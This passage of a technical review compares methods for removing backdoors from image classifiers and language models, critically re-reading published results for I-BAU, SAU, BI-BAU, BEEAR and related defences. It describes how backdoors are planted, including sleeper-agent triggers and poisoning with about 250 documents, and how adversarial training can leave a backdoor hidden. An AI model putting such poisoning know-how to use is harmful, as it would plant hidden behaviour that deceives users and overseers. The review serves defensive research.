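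3. If it is wrong, add the loss −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the repaired model gives to the same wrong answer. The loss is 2.30 when p = 0.9 and 0.11 when p = 0.1.
4. Add the usual loss on the unaltered clean images and update the weights.

I-BAU trains the model towards the correct label, while step 3 only pushes it away from the poisoned model's answer. Classifying the perturbed truck as a ship satisfies the step 3 loss as well as classifying it as a truck, and only the clean images in step 4 push the model towards "truck".

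SAU also alternates between search and repair without I-BAU's hypergradient. Wei and colleagues trace the instability of such alternation to training against irrelevant examples.

The filter does little at first because repair starts from a copy of the poisoned model. The two models give identical outputs at the start, so they share every adversarial example, including those that exploit ordinary weaknesses.

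SAU did not remove WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, although it did on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues point out that WaNet's largest pixel change averaged 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, above SAU's size limit of 0.2, and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, below it. The limit can't be the full explanation, because a white BadNets patch on a dark background changes pixels by up to 1, yet SAU cut the ASR of BadNets to 1.53% and 0.53% on the two datasets.

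### BI-BAU: making the model forget on purpose

Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to cause it deliberately with a method called Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU). They are a different team from the one that ran the 2023 fine-tuning tests.

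They describe a repaired model as having learned three tasks in order: the clean task, the backdoor task and the unlearning task. Unlearning is complete if the final model gives the same outputs as a model that learned only the clean task, on both clean and triggered images. To find out what this requires, they use an approximation that holds for extremely wide networks:

change in f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · Δθ

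Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output for image x with respect to the weights, and Δθ is the change in the weights. Their product is zero when they are at right angles. Unlearning should therefore reverse the weight change that the backdoor caused, while staying at right angles to the directions that matter for clean images. The paper calls this aligning the unlearning task with the backdoor task and keeping it orthogonal to the clean task.

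For some attacks, the backdoor and clean directions overlap, so no update can be both parallel to the backdoor direction and orthogonal to the clean one. Zhu and colleagues put Refool, SIG and Narcissus in this group, and accept some loss of clean accuracy to remove them. Their theory is also weaker for these attacks because it assumes that the backdoor and clean tasks are orthogonal. They use this assumption to justify treating the backdoor as a separate, later task, although real training mixes clean and poisoned images.

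The condition on weights leads to a condition on training images. An image is useful if a clean model would label it correctly but the poisoned model assigns it to the target class, as it does with real triggered images. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the partly repaired model instead. It alternates between improving its guesses at useful images and improving this model.

The inner search combines three terms:

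- **Fool the poisoned model.** The perturbed image should make the original poisoned model predict the target class.
- **Stay recognisable.** The current model should still give the correct label, with probabilities close to those that the poisoned model gave the unaltered image.
- **Point towards the backdoor.** The perturbation changes the features that the network passes to its final layer. This change should align with w_b − w, the difference between the final-layer weights of the poisoned and current models. A setting k controls the angle between the change and the image's original features. At k = 1 the search favours a right angle, which protects the clean task most.

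The weight difference w_b − w is zero when repair begins, and afterwards it contains only the changes made by the repair. It is a good indicator of the backdoor only if the early updates were already weakening the backdoor.

The outer step trains the current model to label the perturbed images correctly while also minimising the usual loss on clean images. It adds two penalties based on Fisher information, which estimates how much a model's predictions depend on each weight. One penalty grows when the repair moves weights that matter for predictions on clean images. The other is 1/(1 + D), where D measures how far the repair has moved the weights that matter for predictions on the perturbed images. This penalty shrinks as D grows, which encourages the repair to change those weights.

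Zhu and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter on models poisoned with four attacks. Plain adversarial training left an average ASR of 5.32%, compared with 1.60% for the full method, but a reactivation attack raised these to 65.67% and 5.50%. With only the terms aimed at the backdoor, ASR after reactivation was 6.82%, so these terms account for most of the method's resistance to reactivation. They also reduced clean accuracy by 4.3 points relative to plain adversarial training, and the accuracy-preserving terms recovered 3.3 of those points.

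The targeted version described so far requires the defender to know the target class. The untargeted version removes this requirement by rewarding any wrong answer from the poisoned model. On CIFAR-10, it left a lower average ASR than the targeted version on a ResNet-18 (1.41% against 4.80%) but a higher one on a vision transformer (5.40% against 2.94%). Zhu and colleagues tested BI-BAU only on vision models and on CLIP, which links images with text, and left generative language models to future work.

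### Why the pixel search does not work on text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A backdoor trigger might be a word such as "SUDO", a phrase such as "Current year: 2024", or several words scattered through the prompt. I-BAU can change pixel values in small steps, but tokens can't be changed that way, so the defender has to swap whole tokens and test the results. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵⁴ possible triggers of 12 tokens, and the defender doesn't know the trigger's length or position. Neural Cleanse's check of each class also fails, because a model that writes free text has no list of classes.

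Adversarial training, which trains a model against bad behaviour that testers elicit, can make a backdoor harder to notice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model misbehave when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training sometimes strengthened the backdoor. A model can learn to recognise its real trigger more precisely and stop reacting to the testers' imitations.

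*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) moved the search to the model's internal representations. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers that each layer updates. These numbers are continuous, so the search can use gradient steps. Zeng and colleagues found that, at the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models, adding the trigger shifted the internal representation in roughly the same direction for every prompt. A trigger that is hard to describe in words could therefore appear at this layer as one perturbation shared across prompts, which is close to what I-BAU assumes about images.

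BEEAR's inner step looks for that shift:

δ* = the δ that minimises the average of [ L(F(x, δ), y_h) − L(F(x, δ), y_s) ]

F(x, δ) is the model's output for prompt x when the defender adds δ to the last five tokens' representations at layer nine. L is the usual loss, y_h is an unwanted response and y_s is a safe one. For harmful requests, y_h was the single word "Sure" and y_s was a refusal. The outer step trains the model to give the safe response despite δ, and also trains it on ordinary questions and answers to keep it useful. Like SAU, the method alternates between the inner and outer steps without computing a hypergradient.

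Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with a search over real tokens, which always placed its tokens at the end of the prompt. The true trigger had 12 tokens.

| True trigger's position | Defence | ASR after repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | Search with 3 tokens | 41.66% | 11.4 hours |
| End of prompt | Search with 12 tokens | 6.55% | 22.7 hours |
| End of prompt | BEEAR | 5.00% | 0.1 hours |
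| Start of prompt | Search with 3 tokens | 87.50% | 10.1 hours |
| Start of prompt | Search with 12 tokens | 79.16% | 20.8 hours |
| Start of prompt | BEEAR | 8.33% | 0.1 hours |

The token search worked only when it had the trigger's correct length and position. BEEAR needs neither, but the defender has to guess what the attacker wants and supply examples of that behaviour, whereas I-BAU counts any wrong label as harmful. Zeng and colleagues say BEEAR may work less well if, for example, the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses and the defender trains against harmful requests in general.

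BEEAR cut ASR to below 10% on all eight backdoored models tested. On a sleeper-agent model, it cut the rate of insecure code from 47% (8 of 17 tasks) to 0%, but with so few tasks this result is uncertain. If the tasks were independent, a true rate as high as 16% would still give zero out of 17 about one time in twenty. The defender also used 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the dataset that had supplied the poisoned training data. They were not the same examples, but a real defender would rarely have such a close match.

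Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also perturb the internal representation, but they compute a separate perturbation for each example and apply it at four layers. The inner step finds a perturbation, within a size limit, that pushes the model towards a harmful response. The outer step uses direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer a harmless response over the harmful one despite the perturbation.

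They tested five models that other researchers had backdoored by corrupting human feedback, and scored responses with a reward model, where higher means safer. For the trigger "SpyL4bb", the score on triggered prompts was −6.95 before repair, −1.27 after preference training alone and 2.78 with latent perturbations added. The trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" still had a large effect after repair, with the model scoring 0.00 on prompts that contained it and 3.95 on prompts that did not.

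Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that one perturbation shared by all examples might better target the main mechanism behind a bad behaviour. BEEAR uses a shared perturbation, but it also differs from their method in layers, losses and training data, so we can't tell from the published results whether sharing the perturbation works better.

| Defence | What the search changes | Shared by all examples? | What the search looks for |
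|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | Pixels | Yes | A change that makes the current model wrong |
| SAU | Pixels | No | A change that gives both models the same wrong answer |
| BI-BAU | Pixels | No | A change that fools the poisoned model but not the current one |
| BEEAR | One hidden layer | Yes | A shift that produces unwanted responses |
| Latent adversarial training | Four hidden layers | No | A shift that produces a chosen harmful response |

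### What attack success rate means for generated text

The criterion for a successful attack on a text generator depends on the type of backdoor. *Patcher* (2026), a paper on repairing backdoored language models, distinguishes standard backdoors, which force one fixed response, from jailbreak backdoors, which make the model comply with any harmful request. A program can check for a fixed response, but deciding whether a model has complied requires judgement.

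Zeng and colleagues measured ASR on harmful requests in two ways. They searched each response for set phrases, such as those typical of a refusal, and they had GPT-4 score it from 1 to 5, counting only the 5s as successes. After the three-token search in the first row of the earlier table, ASR was 41.66% by keywords and 55.00% by GPT-4. On another model, before any repair, it was 88.33% by keywords and 75.83% by GPT-4, so neither measure is always stricter. Sheshadri and colleagues checked a different automated grader by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes it counted may have been false positives.

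ASR needs a baseline even when the judge is accurate. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language-model backdoors, measured ASR with and without the trigger. The table shows results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the backdoored results averaged over five attacks.

| Attacker's goal | Unpoisoned model, with trigger | Backdoored model, without trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
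|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment label | 51.10% | 49.09% | 98.20% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0.25% | 0.30% | 85.28% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 83.21% | 57.63% | 88.88% |

An ASR of 85.28% for refusals is clear evidence of a backdoor, because the unpoisoned model almost never refused. An ASR of 88.88% for harmful requests is much weaker evidence, because the unpoisoned model complied with 83.21% of them. A defence that perfectly restored the unpoisoned model's behaviour would still leave an ASR of about 83%. Useful results for backdoors of this kind include the ASR without the trigger and the unpoisoned model's rates.

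BackdoorLLM's defence results on Llama-2-7B-Chat illustrate a related problem. *CROW* (2024), which trains a model to keep its internal representations consistent across layers, cut the average ASR of refusal backdoors from 84.09% to 4.66%, but left jailbreak backdoors at 85.62%. The benchmark gives two averages for jailbreak ASR without a defence, 84.24% in its attack results and 96.14% in its defence table. The higher figure matches the average for sentiment misclassification in the attack results. CROW is a modest improvement on 96.14%, but measured against 84.24% it did not reduce ASR, and four of the other five methods, including fine-tuning and pruning, changed it by less than 1.5 points.

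The exception was CleanGen, at 42.22%. It checks tokens during generation and doesn't change the weights, so the backdoor stays in the model. Li and colleagues did not include BEEAR in this comparison.

A defence might also leave a model reacting to phrases that resemble the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but different trigger on which the model behaves normally. They use it to show that an attack is precise, but defenders could use it to check for this side effect.

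### Defences from 2026

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) does not require the defender to know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor whose trigger is known, then fine-tunes the model to remove it, on the theory that the two backdoors share internal mechanisms and will disappear together. The idea resembles BI-BAU's alignment condition, but the defender creates the backdoor to align with instead of searching for one.

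Patcher starts from one reported failure, finds the trigger in it and repairs the model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, assume the defender has already identified the trigger. They compare the model's activations to estimate a direction d that represents the backdoor, then edit the weights so that the model can no longer write along it. The basic operation, for a weight matrix W and a direction d of length 1, is

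W′ = W − d dᵀW

Multiplying W′ by any input gives an output with no component along d. NEEDLE applies edits of this kind while protecting the directions involved in refusing requests, and it needs no training. Kim and colleagues report that NEEDLE had the lowest average ASR of the defences they compared, including 0% on attacks that insert malicious code. These results are not comparable with BEEAR's, because BEEAR was designed to avoid having to find the trigger.

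Some attacks also put the backdoor in a part of the model that a defence does not inspect. EmbedX puts it in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers before the other layers process them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a review with its own experiments, found that two repair methods, Safe LoRA and Antidote, did not reliably remove EmbedX. The review attributes this to the methods' lack of direct access to the altered layer, and also lists BEEAR as a defence that EmbedX resists.

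### When a poisoning rate stops being useful

Image researchers usually state an attack's strength as a poisoning rate, often 10%. Souly and colleagues showed that this rate can be misleading for language models. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trigger later made the model write gibberish.

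The attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size and failed with 100. Larger models train on more text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the share of training tokens, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

The pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

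Attacks with the same poisoning rate can therefore differ greatly in strength. At a rate of 1%, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 examples increases the number of poisoned examples from 100 to 1,000. Souly and colleagues did not test image classifiers, so their result may not hold for image attacks, but reporting the number of poisoned examples alongside the rate takes little effort.

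The way poisoned examples are mixed into training matters as well as their number. Models needed more of them to learn the backdoor when each training batch contained many. Souly and colleagues also kept training some backdoored models on clean text. These models all started with an ASR close to 100%, but it fell at different speeds depending on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training. Two poisoned models with the same ASR may therefore differ in how hard they are to repair, and a defence tested on only one of them could look better or worse than it is.

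## What I-BAU's own tests showed and what later tests found

The I-BAU paper describes the method as the only defence that generalised across all eleven attacks in its tests. Other groups have since tested it on different networks, datasets and attacks. In some of their tests it removed the backdoor almost completely, and in others it had no effect.

### The evidence behind the claim

Most of the tests in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* used a small VGG-family network with six convolutional layers, which classified about 85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The team also tested on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. They poisoned 20% of the training images and trained each model for 50 epochs. They repaired the models using 5,000 clean images from the official test set and measured the results on the rest.

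The main tests covered seven triggers. These included BadNets, Blended and two faint patterns, one limited in how many pixels it changes and the other in the overall size of the change. A fifth, "Smooth", is a low-frequency pattern without sharp detail. The last two, a Trojan square and a Trojan watermark, are patterns that an attacker optimises in advance. The team also tested an all-to-all version of BadNets, which moves every image to the next class.

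*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* compared I-BAU with six other defences. Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR reconstruct triggers, while Fine-Pruning and neural attention distillation repair the model without looking for a trigger. The sixth, differentially private training, adds noise so that no single training example has much influence. Unlike the others, it needs the poisoned training data.

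The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. Its last column gives the lowest attack success rate (ASR) among the rival defences that lost less than 10 points of clean accuracy, the team's limit for an acceptable loss.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, before → after I-BAU | ASR, before → after I-BAU | Best rival's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.94% → 83.35% | 98.28% → 12.30% | 8.12% (TABOR) |
| Blended | 84.82% → 82.30% | 99.78% → 12.96% | 13.02% (attention distillation) |
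| Faint, few pixels | 85.36% → 84.08% | 100% → 9.54% | 8.16% (TABOR) |
| Faint, small overall size | 85.26% → 83.48% | 100% → 7.48% | 7.82% (DeepInspect) |
| Smooth | 85.34% → 83.46% | 99.24% → 18.30% | 9.44% (Fine-Pruning) |
| Trojan square | 84.76% → 83.18% | 99.66% → 9.82% | 6.94% (DeepInspect) |
| Trojan watermark | 84.92% → 83.58% | 99.96% → 3.42% | 6.02% (Neural Cleanse) |
| All-to-all BadNets | 86.38% → 80.34% | 85.02% → 10.46% | 56.38% (DeepInspect) |

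I-BAU had the lowest ASR in only four of the eight rows, and in three of those it led by less than three points. Its main advantage was that it kept ASR below 20%, the team's threshold for a successful defence, on every attack, while each rival failed on at least three. The exact figures depend partly on when the team stopped I-BAU, because on CIFAR-10 they reported its results at the point where its clean accuracy matched the best rival's.

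The team also treated an ASR near 10% on CIFAR-10 as good enough, because random guessing would pick the target class that often. But a network with 85% accuracy that spreads its errors evenly puts under 2% of images from other classes into the target class. Unless the ASR figures include images that belong to the target class, 12.30% is several times what an unpoisoned model would score.

The results were better on GTSRB. After 100 rounds, ASR was at most 5.11% for the seven triggers and 0.04% for the all-to-all attack. Clean accuracy rose in every case, because the 5,000 clean images were new training data for the model.

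The hardest test planted all seven triggers in one model, each with its own target class. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU cut the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, but it took more than 200 rounds and clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. Neural attention distillation did slightly better on average ASR (10.93%), with almost the same clean accuracy. On GTSRB, I-BAU cut the average ASR to 4.18% and again raised clean accuracy.

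### Where the original tests were thin

The I-BAU team varied the size of the clean set and the poisoning rate for only one attack, the Trojan watermark on CIFAR-10. With 100 clean images, I-BAU cut the attack's ASR from 99.96% to 4.00%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. With so few images, Neural Cleanse, TABOR and Fine-Pruning left the backdoor almost intact, and the other two rival defences that use a clean set lost far more accuracy than I-BAU. However, the team observe in an appendix that I-BAU finds the two Trojan triggers more easily than others because they are optimised patterns. Both sensitivity tests therefore used one of the easiest triggers, and the results give little indication of how I-BAU would handle Blended with 100 images.

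I-BAU worked less well at lower poisoning rates in its original tests, and later results bear this out. It left an ASR of 3.42% at a 20% poisoning rate, 9.78% at 5% and 13.08% at 0.5%. The team had described 20% as a severe case for defenders, but it was the easiest of the three for I-BAU.

The other four of the eleven attacks do not simply add a fixed pattern to each image. The team tested them only on CIFAR-10, with settings that varied between attacks.

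- **Semantic replacement** swaps the whole image for one picture of Hello Kitty. I-BAU cut ASR from 100% to 0%, but every test input is the same picture, so ASR can only be 0% or 100%.
- **WaNet** fell from 99.62% to 10.80%, and clean accuracy from 94.36% to 92.86%. Here the team used a downloaded model with a larger design, PreActResNet18, and a learning rate of 0.0001 in place of the 0.1 given for the main tests.
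- **The input-aware attack** fell from 99.20% to 9.58%, also on PreActResNet18, with less than a point of accuracy lost.
- **The hidden-trigger attack** keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images. At its published strength, its ASR was only 18.30%, so the team raised the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 50 and fine-tuned a clean model on the poisoned data. This gave an ASR of 89.00%, which I-BAU cut to 11.10% after 20 rounds and 0.23% after 90.

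The hidden-trigger attack was the only one of the eleven that left the training labels correct, and it reached a high attack success rate only after the I-BAU team strengthened it. The evidence for the claim about eleven attacks came from tests of seven triggers on one small network, plus four case studies.

### The same dataset with other networks

In 2023 Wei and colleagues compared I-BAU with their own defence, SAU. They used BackdoorBench's default settings, a clean set of 5% of the training data, and two networks: PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG19, a much deeper relative of the original small network. In 2026 Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, tested I-BAU on ResNet-18, also with a 5% clean set. The table gives the ASR that remained after I-BAU on CIFAR-10. The first column comes from the I-BAU team, the next three from Wei and colleagues and the last from Zhu and colleagues. Percentages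 in the column headings are poisoning rates.

| Attack | Original test | PreAct-ResNet18, 10% | PreAct-ResNet18, 5% | VGG19, 10% | ResNet-18, 10% (SIG 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12.30% | 1.21% | 2.51% | 25.72% | 1.50% |
| Blended | 12.96% | 13.99% | 35.89% | 59.86% | 46.40% |
| Smooth (low-frequency) | 18.30% | 21.83% | 34.61% | 79.10% | Not tested |
| Input-aware | 9.58% | 63.36% | 7.63% | 26.22% | 4.30% |
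| SIG | Not tested | 1.28% | 5.73% | 90.89% | 93.62% |

On the two ResNet designs, I-BAU removed BadNets at least as well as in the original test. Its result against WaNet also held up, with an ASR of 4.24% on PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poisoning rate and 2.80% on ResNet-18. Testing only these two attacks on these networks would have confirmed the original claim.

The poisoning rate explains some of the differences. On PreAct-ResNet18, halving the rate raised the remaining ASR for four of the five attacks, in line with the I-BAU team's own results for the Trojan watermark. This may be because a model trained on more triggered images reacts to a wider range of trigger-like patterns, which makes the backdoor easier to find. I-BAU did better in BackdoorBench's own tests, where it worked at every poisoning rate against all but a few attacks.

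I-BAU's results also depend on the network, but neither of the two networks compared here was harder in every test. On CIFAR-10, VGG19 was much harder for I-BAU than PreAct-ResNet18, and the average ASR on VGG19 was 44.48% over seven attacks. On GTSRB the order reversed for Blended, which kept an ASR of 86.45% on PreAct-ResNet18 but only 0.79% on VGG19. The VGG19 in these tests lacked batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales the signals inside a network, while the small VGG in I-BAU's own tests had it. That could explain why results on one VGG did not carry over to another, but it can't explain the reversal between datasets.

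A defence can lower ASR without restoring correct predictions on triggered images. In the GTSRB test on VGG19 where Blended's ASR fell to 0.79%, robust accuracy was only 16.55%, so the repaired model still misread about five out of six triggered signs. The I-BAU paper's tables report only clean accuracy and ASR, so they cannot show whether something similar happened in its own tests.

The input-aware attack kept an ASR of 63.36% at a 10% poisoning rate but 7.63% at 5%, on the same network and in the same paper. This runs against the trend for the other attacks, and both the I-BAU team and Zhu and colleagues reduced the input-aware attack's ASR to below 10% at a 10% poisoning rate. Neither gap has been explained, though the 63.36% may come from one unlucky run.

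The results for Blended are also puzzling. At the same poisoning rate and on closely related networks, its attack success rate after I-BAU was 13.99% in one test and 46.40% in another. Clean accuracy fell by 4.8 points in the first test and only 1.0 in the second, so I-BAU probably changed the first model more. Differences in the number of rounds, the learning rate or the poisoned models themselves could have caused this.

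### Datasets with more classes

I-BAU's original tests used datasets with at most 43 classes. Wei and colleagues also tested it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and it mostly failed there. The table shows ASR at a 10% poisoning rate.

| Attack | No defence, PreAct-ResNet18 | I-BAU, PreAct-ResNet18 | I-BAU, VGG19 | SAU, PreAct-ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 98.31% | 100.0% | 0.53% |
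| Blended | 99.71% | 92.96% | 98.88% | 0.06% |
| Input-aware | 98.85% | 56.12% | 58.66% | 0.33% |
| Smooth (low-frequency) | 98.57% | 88.04% | 86.89% | 0.97% |

I-BAU barely reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets, the oldest and simplest of these attacks. At a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR was still 96.58% on PreAct-ResNet18 and 99.9% on VGG19.

A shortage of clean images may partly explain I-BAU's failure on Tiny ImageNet, but it can't be the whole explanation. Five per cent of Tiny ImageNet is 5,000 images, or 25 per class. The same share of CIFAR-10 gives 250 per class, and I-BAU's own tests used about 500 per class. However, SAU and Neural Cleanse both removed the backdoor with the same Tiny ImageNet images, and Neural Cleanse cut BadNets' attack success rate to 0.10%.

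The type of search may matter more. Wei and colleagues also tried plain adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet, with a separate perturbation for each image. It cut attack success to 2.48% for BadNets and 13.68% for the low-frequency trigger, but clean accuracy fell from 56% to about 47%. With 200 classes, a model may have many ordinary weaknesses that a single shared perturbation can exploit, and I-BAU may use its rounds to repair those. The default settings are another possible cause. I-BAU lowered the BadNets model's accuracy by only 3.6 points, which is consistent with too weak a repair. Running I-BAU for longer or with a higher learning rate would help separate these explanations.

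Abad and colleagues found the opposite problem. Even on models that had never been poisoned, I-BAU left clean accuracy near 40% on CIFAR-100, and accuracy collapsed on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. The defence alone therefore caused the damage. I-BAU changed these models too much, whereas in the earlier case it changed the model too little to remove the backdoor. A poorly chosen learning rate or number of rounds could produce either result, so the failures may come from settings chosen for small datasets rather than from a limit of the method. The original claim still does not extend to these datasets, because nobody has shown settings that work on them.

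### Attacks that keep the correct labels

In the 2026 tests, I-BAU failed most seriously against the two clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus. After the defence, SIG still succeeded on 93.62% of triggered images and Narcissus on 99.68%.

For SIG, the poisoning rate probably explains much of the difference from the 1.28% that Wei and colleagues measured on PreAct-ResNet18. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, which was every training image in the target class, because SIG alters only images of that class. Their model had never seen a clean example of the class, and its clean accuracy was only 84.48%, compared with about 93% for several other attacks. Because the clean set contained something new for the model to learn, even ordinary training on it would have changed the weights a lot. Zhu and colleagues poisoned 2.5% of the data, or a quarter of the target class, so their model had learned the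 class from clean images too. They also chose a different target class. This explanation doesn't fit VGG19, where SIG's ASR was still 90.89% with every image in the class poisoned.

Narcissus, again with only 25 poisoned images, is probably hard to remove because its trigger resembles the target class, which makes it difficult to unlearn one without the other. I-BAU's failure here agrees with what Zeng and colleagues reported in the Narcissus paper. Yi Zeng is the first author of both that paper and the I-BAU paper, and researchers have little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own earlier defence, although they did have a new attack to promote. One appendix of the I-BAU paper ends by looking forward to the first attack that could evade the defence.

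### One average, two readings

Zhu and colleagues write that I-BAU performs poorly against most backdoor attacks. Their own table does not support this. Its eight ASRs after I-BAU are:

| Attack | ASR after I-BAU |
|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.50% |
| WaNet | 2.80% |
| Input-aware | 4.30% |
| ISSBA (a different faint trigger for each image) | 9.60% |
| Refool | 12.30% |
| Blended | 46.40% |
| SIG | 93.62% |
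| Narcissus | 99.68% |

I-BAU stopped five of the eight attacks and failed badly on the other three. The five all ended below 13% and averaged 6.1%. The average over all eight is 33.77%, but no attack ended near that figure, and the three failures account for almost all of it. Without SIG and Narcissus, the average would be 12.8%.

The same paper's text also gives the ASR of Narcissus after BTI-DBF, a defence that reconstructs triggers, as 80.88%, but its table lists that figure for Neural Cleanse and 1.44% for BTI-DBF. Two of the paper's tables cover the same network and dataset and report the same accuracy and ASR for the poisoned model, yet Blended's ASR after BTI-DBF is 5.60% in one and 82.60% in the other. Either the results vary greatly between runs or one of the figures is wrong. I-BAU appears in only one of these tables, so its 46.40% for Blended can't be checked against a second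 measurement.

### How SAU and BI-BAU scored

The 2026 tests put all three unlearning defences through the same eight attacks on ResNet-18.

| Defence | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.91% | 99.64% | 100% (Blended) |
| I-BAU | 86.78% | 33.77% | 99.68% (Narcissus) |
| SAU | 83.82% | 9.96% | 35.22% (SIG) |
| BI-BAU, target class known | 85.57% | 4.80% | 15.08% (Narcissus) |
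| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 85.60% | 1.41% | 4.10% (Refool) |

SAU's advantage over I-BAU comes from the hard attacks. On Blended, SAU left an ASR of 8.00% and I-BAU left 46.40%. On Narcissus, SAU left 10.30% and I-BAU left 99.68%. I-BAU left a slightly lower ASR than SAU on BadNets, the input-aware attack and ISSBA, and it kept about three points more clean accuracy on average. BI-BAU did better still on average, but it lost a lot of clean accuracy on the clean-label attacks. When the target class was unknown, it cut SIG's ASR to 0.51%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.81% to 78.29%. I-BAU kept 85.81% clean accuracy on the same model, but the backdoor still worked.

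In the VGG19 tests on CIFAR-10, SAU's average ASR was 3.92% against I-BAU's 44.48%, but this gap overstates SAU's advantage. On BadNets, SAU cut ASR to 0.08% but classified only 32.77% of the triggered images correctly, while I-BAU left ASR at 25.72% and classified 63.24% correctly. SAU seems to have moved many of these images from the attacker's target class to other wrong classes. Its average robust accuracy was still higher, at 49.73% against 43.75%.

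Zhu and colleagues also compared the repaired models' internal activations with those of the poisoned models, using a score from 0 to 1, where lower values suggest that less of the backdoor remains. I-BAU, SAU and BI-BAU all cut WaNet's ASR to below 3%, but I-BAU scored 0.68 while the other two scored 0.18. By this measure, I-BAU stopped the model from responding to the trigger without removing much of the backdoor.

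### When authors test a rival

Every group that proposed a defence found that its own performed best. This can happen without dishonesty, because authors know how to tune their own method, run the others at default settings, and choose which attacks to include. The eight attacks in BI-BAU's main comparison included Refool, SIG and Narcissus, which BI-BAU removes with some loss of clean accuracy.

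I-BAU benefited from the same effect in its own paper. On GTSRB, the paper reports that neural attention distillation left clean accuracy at only 15.19% after BadNets and 10.06% after Smooth. It explains that the method's published code was used unchanged, including a step that randomly flips images left to right. Flipping a traffic sign can change its meaning, and this step could have been turned off. When Wei and colleagues ran the same defence on GTSRB, clean accuracy was 98.69% and the BadNets attack success rate fell to 0.63%.

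Wei and colleagues seem to have taken some care with the competing defences. For adversarial neuron pruning, they replaced the recommended threshold with one that worked better. They ran I-BAU at the defaults of BackdoorBench, which several of them had helped to build before SAU existed, so they did not pick those settings to make SAU look good. But defaults are not tuned to each dataset, and one that suits CIFAR-10 may be wrong for Tiny ImageNet.

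The best evidence comes from researchers with no stake in the comparison. Zhu and colleagues had a reason to make both SAU and I-BAU look weak, but no obvious reason to favour either, and they too found that SAU had a much lower average ASR than I-BAU. Abad and colleagues were reviewing the field, so their result on unpoisoned models is the least likely to reflect a rival's bias. The evidence that I-BAU fails on Tiny ImageNet is weaker, because it comes from one team's tests at settings that nobody appears to have tuned for that dataset.

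## Counting the compute an evaluation needs

Finding out whether better settings would rescue I-BAU on Tiny ImageNet would take a lot of computing. Trying five settings against four attacks on two networks, three times each, would take 120 repairs, and Tiny ImageNet is one of the more expensive datasets to work with. An evaluator can estimate the cost of such a test before starting. It has five parts:

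- **Training** a poisoned model for each combination of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate
- **Running the defence** on each of these models
- **Tuning** the defence, which means running it again at other settings
- **Running baselines**, the rival defences it has to beat
- **Repeating** runs to see how much the results vary

An evaluator who stores the poisoned models has to train them only once, however many defences and settings they test. The other four parts multiply together.

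### The price of one repair

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* gives a rule for how I-BAU's running time grows:

time ∝ K × 5 × (one training epoch on the clean set)

Each of the K rounds repeats the solver 5 times, so with 5,000 clean images, one round takes about as much compute as training on 25,000 images. The poisoned CIFAR-10 models had trained for 50 epochs on 50,000 images, or 2.5 million in total. By this estimate, a one-round repair takes 1% of the compute used to train the model, and a 100-round repair takes as much as the training did. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the steps that search for the perturbation, and because a solver step takes more compute than an ordinary gradient.

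The number of rounds therefore matters more than anything else in the rule. In the I-BAU tests, one round was enough for most attacks with one trigger and one target class, but the tests on GTSRB used 100 rounds, and seven triggers on CIFAR-10 took more than 200.

The team also timed each defence on attacks with one trigger and one target class. The table gives the average number of seconds each took to bring ASR below 20%.

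| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Main source of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 6.82 | 7.84 | Five epochs on the clean set per round |
| Fine-Pruning | 45.33 | 83.78 | More than 100 rounds of pruning |
| Neural attention distillation | 79.90 | 79.14 | About 60 epochs on the clean set |
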